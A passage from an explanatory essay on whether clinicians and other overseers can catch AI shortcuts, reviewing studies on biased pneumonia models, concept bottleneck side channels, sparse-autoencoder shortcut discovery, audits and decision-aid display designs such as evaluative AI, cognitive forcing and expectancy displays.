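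The problem in this invented example also occurs in real systems. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to test whether pneumonia models worked at hospitals that had not supplied their training data, and found that performance varied. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, later research found that models for detecting COVID-19 could rely on confounding features of the X-rays instead of the disease.

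### Clinicians and a model that relied on age

Even when an explanation can show the shortcut, people may not act on it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI model's predictions, and the model was systematically biased in three of those six. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

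Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Adding the reported changes to that baseline gives their accuracy with AI:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heatmaps raised it by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have lowered accuracy slightly further or reversed up to about two-thirds of the drop, but they very probably did not reverse all of it.

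One of the biased models predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap from this model that highlights bones outside the lungs, apparently because low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

A display that named "low bone density" might have worked better, since a doctor would know at once that it isn't a sign of pneumonia. But a display limited to a list of pneumonia cues would have left out bone density and shown a lung finding instead, hiding the one visible sign that something was wrong.

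### True facts that the model ignored

Familiar information can make people accept a system more readily, even if all of it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 members of the public a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, which is lower than the 94.8% accuracy of predicting that everyone would pass.

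One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two, and the paper's measure of overreliance rose from 75.3% to 89.3%. In the first group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Three people partly identified what the model relied on, but nobody identified it fully.

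The participants were not experts, and the charts and the similar candidates always appeared together, so either could have caused the effect. The study is still directly relevant to expert cues because grades are a sensible basis for predicting exam results, and people who saw them displayed could easily assume that the model used them.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A concept-based explanation can reveal a shortcut if someone thinks to test for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with known shortcuts. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. They counted a model as relying on the tag only if adding it to other X-rays changed the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85%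 of the time.

The researchers tested several kinds of explanation, including TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a user-defined concept. When they defined the tag as a concept, TCAV revealed that the model relied on it. When they tested only the clinical concepts, the badly flawed model's scores did not differ significantly from a sound model's, which illustrates the vocabulary problem. TCAV struggled to detect reliance on a blurred background even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

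They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds. About half of the people had trained a machine learning model, and some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
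|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected the flawed model only when they had both the warning and TCAV. The ratings fit that conclusion, but with TCAV, the median ratings of the sound and flawed models differed by one point whether or not people were warned. The warning seems to have made people more suspicious of both models rather than better at telling them apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

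*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. But it evaluates the explanation methods themselves, so it doesn't show whether a person looking at the explanations would notice the shortcuts.

### Training a model until its explanations look right

A developer who finds that a model's explanations point to the wrong things can train the model to produce better ones. This method, called *explanation-guided learning*, assumes that correcting the explanations will also correct the model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested that assumption in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, using small images of clothing pasted onto photographs. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that usually went with one type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image.

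Some of their training methods penalised heatmaps that highlighted anything except the clothing. These methods increased the share of the heatmap that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer predicted the answer. Other methods changed the training images, for instance by showing the clothing without its surroundings, and these raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. They worked best for the square and the backgrounds, and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing.

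Neither kind of training reliably made the explanations more faithful. In one case, a combination of methods made the model more accurate and less dependent on the coloured square, and its heatmaps shifted to the clothing. But the heatmaps became less faithful, apparently because they had changed more than the model had. Before the training, a heatmap that highlighted the square could be highly faithful because the model relied on the square.

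These images were artificial and the explanations were heatmaps, so the numbers won't carry over to lists of cues, but the danger probably will. If the developer of the pneumonia model kept training it until radiologists approved of its reasons, the model might still rely on the label, but its explanations would no longer look wrong, which was their most useful property.

### Valid signals that experts do not know

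An explanation can also look wrong when the system is right. In a study by Nagendran and colleagues, intensive care doctors found some of the features listed in the explanations physiologically implausible. The researchers describe a paradox in which AI's strengths include finding patterns in large datasets that clinicians can't see, but clinicians who judge an explanation by its physiological plausibility probably won't find such a pattern persuasive. An overseer who rejects every unfamiliar reason will reject good advice, which is underreliance.

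Experts' lists of cues have been incomplete before. Neonatal nurses recognised signs of infection that the medical literature had not yet described, and a system that cited those signs at the time would have looked wrong to anyone who knew only the textbooks.

Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the field. Experts can recognize a hospital tag as spurious, but they can't judge a pattern they have never seen without testing it, for example by checking whether it still predicts the disease at hospitals with different scanners, labels and patients.

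Even a signal that passes such a test can mislead an overseer. For example, old age makes pneumonia more likely, but a doctor already takes the patient's age into account. If the doctor then defers to a model that has only worked out the patient's age from the bones, the doctor counts age twice.

### Showing the share of "other factors"

The display could admit that the named cues are not the whole story. The unlabelled units that developers add to make up for an incomplete list of concepts form a *side channel* from the image to the answer. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an unconstrained channel of this kind as inscrutable and prone to leakage. Its influence is measurable, though. Suppose a pneumonia model computes

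score = −1 + 0.5 × (opacity) + 2.5 × (other factors)

With both values at 1, the score is 2 and the probability of pneumonia is 0.88. Without the other factors, the score is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. A radiologist who saw both probabilities on the screen could tell that the opacity alone would not have produced the verdict.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, use this comparison to score a whole model by the share of cases in which its answer stays the same after they disable the side channel. Models trained only for accuracy scored poorly, even on a task where the named concepts were sufficient. Measuring accuracy does not detect this reliance on the side channel. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), removing up to 55% of a model's concepts hardly changed its accuracy, because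 the side channel made up for them.

Debot and Marra also trained models to depend less on the side channel. This lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75% for one simple model that judged from photographs whether celebrities were young. But simple models that had to add up handwritten digits could either be accurate or rely on the named concepts, not both.

The figure is seriously limited because it covers only information that bypasses the named cues. In the Hospital A example, the label affects the decision through the value for "opacity in the lower lobe", so the share of other factors would be zero and the explanation would look complete. High accuracy in detecting opacities would not rule this out either, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes of concepts in general. A small share of other factors is therefore little reassurance, though a large one is a good reason for caution. Radiologists also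 can't tell from the figure whether the other factors are a shortcut or a discovery.

### Finding the concepts inside the model

Researchers can also start from the model and ask what its internal features represent. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each active for only a few inputs. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are especially useful for discovering concepts nobody had in mind, including shortcuts and unknown predictors of health outcomes.

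Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried this on a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. The patients who most need a diagnosis haven't been treated yet, so they have no drain.

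The researchers trained a model on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. They tested it on all four combinations of disease and drain. The model was right only 33.3% of the time in its worst group, compared with 56% for a model trained on balanced data.

To find the shortcut, the researchers took the 120 internal features that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from the others. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label each feature and rate how likely it was to be something other than evidence of the disease. The features it picked out included drains, heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image's borders. When the researchers trained the diagnostic model not to rely on these features, several versions performed as well as or better than the model trained on balanced data.

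This is the most promising of the remedies because its vocabulary comes from the model rather than from a list of expert cues. But the researchers told the language model to look for things like medical equipment, and they chose their settings using test cases in which they already knew who had a drain. The final test had only 25 patients in each group, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The language model also judged features by what doctors already count as evidence, so it could have discarded a valid sign that medicine has not yet recognised.

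Asking experts to choose among discovered concepts has the same drawback. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) generate several sets of concepts that predict the answer about equally well and let an expert pick the set that best fits their expectations. On intensive care data, their method found four of the five concepts the researchers had defined, but missed blood pressure. An expert choosing this way would probably avoid a set that included a hospital label, but would also tend to avoid one that included a real discovery.

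### Audits by people who do not decide the case

The radiologist at Hospital A can't discover the shortcut because every X-ray there has the same label, but an auditor with images from both hospitals can. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a suitable test for systems that classify text. The test takes cases where a suspected cue is present but the answer that usually goes with it is wrong, and checks whether the system gives that answer more often than when the cue is absent. Cues that show this difference then get a second test with edited inputs.

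To screen the pneumonia model, the auditor would compare its outputs for patients without pneumonia at the two hospitals. The model outputs "pneumonia" for all 40 such patients at Hospital A and none of the 90 at Hospital B. This difference is obvious in a table of all 130 patients, but no radiologist could see it in a single X-ray, however good the explanation. The auditor could then warn the radiologists at Hospital A to disregard the model's outputs.

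Auditors have time to make such comparisons, with no patient waiting for an answer. But they still have to suspect the label, or find it with a method like the one Fel and colleagues used. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds that shortcuts may appear only in certain subsets of images, so averages over all the images can hide them. An audit also can't show what the model relied on in an individual case. If it finds that a model usually relies on the lungs but sometimes on a drain, the radiologist still has to work out which one it relied on this time.

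## How should cues be presented so that an overseer checks them?

An audit can warn radiologists that a model is unreliable at their hospital, but someone still has to judge each patient from what is on the screen. In most experiments so far, the screen showed a verdict and the cues that supported it. Designers can also leave out the verdict, add evidence against it, ask for the overseer's own judgment first, or state what should happen next if the verdict is right. Most of these options take more of the overseer's time or lose some of the benefit of good advice.

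### Cues without a recommendation

People can't accept a recommendation without checking it if they never see one. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this idea with 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot had to divert to another airport in three situations, using one of four versions of a decision aid. Every version had a table listing nearby airports' runways, weather and distance.

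- **Recommendations:** in an emergency, the aid recommended up to three airports and highlighted weak points in yellow or red.
- **Continuous support:** the aid never recommended an airport, but showed the highlights throughout the flight, even when nothing was wrong.
- **Both:** the aid showed highlights during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.
- **No AI:** the pilot had only the table, and only in an emergency.

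In the third situation, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid's first choice was Hanover, which is nearby and has good ground connections. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the aid did not take traffic into account. To catch this error, pilots had to look beyond the displayed cues. Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as overrelying if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

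| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |
| No AI | 1 of 8 |

The pilots with the plain table did best, but only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant. A difference of six pilots against four could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that leaving out the recommendations helped.

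The highlights could mislead pilots even when the aid made no explicit recommendation, because colouring a cue red is already a mild recommendation. Berlin was a good alternative to Hanover, but the aid marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots who saw the plain table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw the highlights also thought it was harmless, but found the red hard to ignore.

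Leaving out recommendations did not slow the pilots down. After an engine failure, pilots with continuous support decided an average of 99 seconds sooner than those with no AI, compared with 85 seconds for those with recommendations. In interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know what the displayed information covered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. Only three asked why the aid had recommended a particular airport.

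The choice of cues matters too. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat a display as a collection of "reasoning cues", which are any separate pieces of information from an AI, including patient features, risk scores and other doctors' decisions. They asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to think aloud while choosing treatments for four complicated sepsis patients.

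Unusual features made the doctors check again. The display flagged one patient's history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids, although a recent scan had found no current disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for other signs of how well her heart was working and decided she could tolerate more fluid. The researchers saw no influence from features typical of similar patients.

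This suggests that a melanoma display might prompt doctors to check more if it also showed the features that don't fit the diagnosis. The evidence is thin, though, because few doctors saw each display and the researchers did not measure whether the doctors' decisions improved. Merely mentioning a treatment also led more doctors to consider it. For another patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI.

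A larger experiment by some of the same researchers gives a reason to keep recommendations. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians one of three kinds of advice on difficult cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| Advice | Optimal treatment chosen |
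|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

No kind of advice differed significantly from no advice, but a single recommendation was significantly better than a list of options to avoid. This is surprising because physicians who always followed the recommendations would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Instead, they often changed a poor recommendation to a similar but better treatment. A single recommendation may give experts something specific to improve.

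The recommendations still influenced physicians, who chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. The experiment doesn't show how physicians would have done with evidence alone, because the alternatives it offered were lists of treatments, not cues.

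### Reasons on both sides

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes *evaluative AI*. The overseer chooses which possibilities to consider, and the system provides evidence for and against each one, without having to recommend any of them. Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, and that the usual explanation makes this worse by justifying that answer.

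Miller sketches a display for diagnosing skin cancer that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. If the dermatologist selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The dermatologist can then select melanoma and see the evidence for and against that.

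Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, built a tool like this. It finds named concepts in an image of a mole and calculates the *weight of evidence* that each provides for the selected diagnosis. The standard definition is

weight = ln [P(cue | diagnosis true) / P(cue | diagnosis false)]

Suppose a sign appears in 40% of melanomas and 15% of harmless moles. Finding it has a weight of ln(0.40 / 0.15), or +0.98. Not finding it has a weight of ln(0.60 / 0.85), or −0.35, so its absence is evidence against melanoma, but only about a third as strong as the evidence for melanoma when it is present. The model in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) adds up the weights, and a clinician who thinks a cue is irrelevant can set its weight to zero. Adding the weights counts the same evidence twice when two signs tend to occur together.

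Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. This may be less likely when the evidence is easy to reach, as in Warren and colleagues' experiment, where most people opened every document. Evaluative AI also takes more effort, so Miller recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. The theory is still developing, and *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a long-term research agenda for giving it a formal basis.

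Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment included a version of evaluative AI. Recommendations had lowered people's criterion by 0.19. When people explored the evidence without a recommendation, their criterion was 0.09 lower than that of people without AI, not a significant difference. When people could explore alternatives but also saw a recommendation, their criterion was 0.21 lower, so exploring did not cancel the recommendation's effect.

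This is modest support for leaving out the recommendation, because the difference between 0.19 and 0.09 could be due to chance. It was clearer that people without a recommendation were slower. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation, and were no more accurate.

A display can also keep the system's answer and add arguments for and against it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested this with 125 people who had finished high school. Each person judged whether each of a language model's answers to eight difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. In the table, "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and the *d′* values are calculated from the acceptance rates.

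| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 60.4% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 56.2% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| An argument for the answer | 58.3% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
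| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

People who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones just as well as people who saw arguments on both sides, so the *d′* values don't support the paper's conclusion that only two-sided arguments improved this ability. The two formats differed in their effect on the criterion. The full reasoning made people more willing to accept answers in general, while two-sided arguments left their willingness almost unchanged. Two-sided arguments are therefore the better choice where a missed error is especially harmful.

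The introduction also reports that written reasoning and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but in the paper's results, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in *d′* could be due to chance.

Experts may benefit less from two-sided arguments. When participants said they knew the answer to a question immediately, they judged the model's answer correctly 80% of the time if they saw only that answer, but 61.5% of the time if they also saw arguments on both sides. This comparison probably rests on very few judgments, but it is still a reason for caution because a dermatologist looking at a mole is more like these participants than like those who had no idea of the answer. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, two opposing arguments made no clear difference.

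### Judgment before advice

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people's quick reactions so that they think before accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. It was wrong a quarter of the time, always because it had missed the main source of carbohydrate.

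Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient this often:

- **No AI:** 49%
- **Immediate suggestion:** 8%
- **Cognitive forcing:** 27%

Forcing therefore undid a little under half of the damage. But across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was usually right, these totals imply that forcing made people about five points less accurate when its suggestion was good. People also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that helped them resist bad suggestions.

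This experiment is relevant to expert cues because the AI's list omitted the crucial ingredient, which was visible in the photograph. Half of the people without AI found it, but almost nobody who was immediately shown the list and suggestion did. The wrong suggestion may have caused most of the harm, but the list evidently did not prompt people to look for what was missing.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested three forms of it in an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. None reduced the bias caused by AI recommendations, and forcing was especially ineffective for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

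Committing to an answer first may not protect people much either. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for managing diabetes. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer, then received one of six further kinds of support. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 71% to 80% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 42% to 26% when the AI was wrong. In 94 of the 203 cases where someone had the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI, they gave up the right answer. Everyone answered alone first, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have done even worse seeing the AI's answer first.

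One kind of support, questions about the AI's suggestion, reduced people's trust and did not significantly improve their accuracy, although only 18 people received it. It did help some of them notice false cues. One participant complained that the AI "kept saying that there was pizza on the plate" when there clearly wasn't.

Judging first may add little work for experts, because they usually have to examine the case anyway. One doctor in the sepsis study wanted to look through the patient's data before seeing what the AI had flagged.

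### What should happen next

The commander at the plastics factory realised his mistake when the smoke didn't turn white within a minute. A display could help overseers catch errors the same way by stating what they should see next if the assessment is right, when they should see it, and what to suspect if they don't. Recognition theory suggests this design because expectations are part of recognising a situation. Miller's proposal draws on a related theory by Klein and colleagues, in which people's current idea of a situation guides what information they look for.

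Doctors already use treatment this way. In the sepsis study, one doctor proposed giving a patient 250 to 500 millilitres of fluid quickly to see how she responded. For a patient with low blood pressure, an expectancy display might show "too little fluid" as the likely cause, with a prediction that the pressure will rise after the next 500 millilitres. If it doesn't rise, the doctor should consider other causes.

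A prediction is a useful test only if it would probably fail when the assessment is wrong. Suppose a doctor is 80% confident in an assessment, and the predicted rise in pressure occurs in 90% of cases where the assessment is right and 30% where it is wrong. The doctor's confidence should increase to 92% if the pressure rises and drop to 36% if it doesn't. But if the rise also occurs in 80% of the cases where the assessment is wrong, its absence should lower confidence only to 67%. Designers should therefore choose observations that are much more likely under one competing assessment than under another.

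Unlike reasons, expectancies test the assessment itself. If a pneumonia model relied on a hospital label, checking the opacity it displays can't reveal that. But a prediction about how the patient will respond to treatment can still fail and expose a wrong diagnosis, whatever the model relied on.

The main drawback is delay, because someone has to check the prediction later, and a surgeon can't wait for an outcome before deciding whether to operate. People may also explain away a failed prediction, as naval officers often did with conflicting data about aircraft. A specific prediction with a deadline might make that harder, but this is a guess. None of the experiments with pilots, doctors or students described above included an expectancy display, so the support for it comes from theory and from the few incidents in which fire commanders caught their own mistakes this way.

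### A display for one mole

Suppose a dermatologist uses the simple melanoma model with three hard concepts: an irregular pigment network, a blue-white veil and symmetry. The model has detected an irregular network and no veil. One edge of the mole is outside the photograph, so nobody can tell whether the mole is symmetrical, but the model has treated it as asymmetrical. The photograph also shows a ruler beside the mole. The model outputs "melanoma" with a probability of 0.73.

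The dermatologist records their own diagnosis before seeing the first three columns below. The fourth column is for the reader and shows how much experimental support each part has.

| Part of the display | Content | Probability of melanoma if this changes | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | Irregular pigment network, outlined | 0.27 if the network is regular | Mixed: helped people catch errors in emails, but not clearly with birds or moles |
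| Cue absent | No blue-white veil | 0.92 if there is a veil | Indirect: people overlooked ingredients missing from an AI's list |
| Unknown | Symmetry, because one edge is out of view | 0.31 if the mole is symmetrical | Not tested separately: part of the Navy's "basis for assessment" display |
| Assumption | The ruler did not affect the result | 0.73, unchanged, when the model runs again with the ruler erased | Not tested separately: the Navy's display also listed assumptions |
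| Expectancy | A photograph of the whole mole should show that it is asymmetrical | 0.31 if it doesn't | Theory only |

The experiment with meals gives some support for recording a diagnosis first, but forcing failed in the psychiatric experiment. The evidence for the third column is also mixed. The column does in advance what people did themselves when they could change concept values. Being able to change those values may have helped people with birds but did not clearly help with emails.

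An ordinary expert-cue explanation would list only the irregular network. The dermatologist could confirm the network was there and accept the diagnosis without learning that the AI had also relied on a guess about symmetry. Here, the third column shows that a symmetrical mole would reverse the diagnosis, so the dermatologist has a good reason to take a wider photograph. Looking again for a veil is less urgent, because finding one would only strengthen the diagnosis.

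Each figure shows the effect of a single change, so the figures don't show how changes combine. If the network turned out to be regular and the mole symmetrical, for example, the probability would fall to 0.06. Erasing the ruler also rules out only that shortcut, and the model could still be using others that no one thought to test.

The full display takes longer to read than a single cue, so a clinic might reserve it for cases like this one, where one correction could reverse the diagnosis. The display also needs a model that calculates its diagnosis from the cues shown, and the two-headed classifier in the 2025 melanoma study did not work that way.
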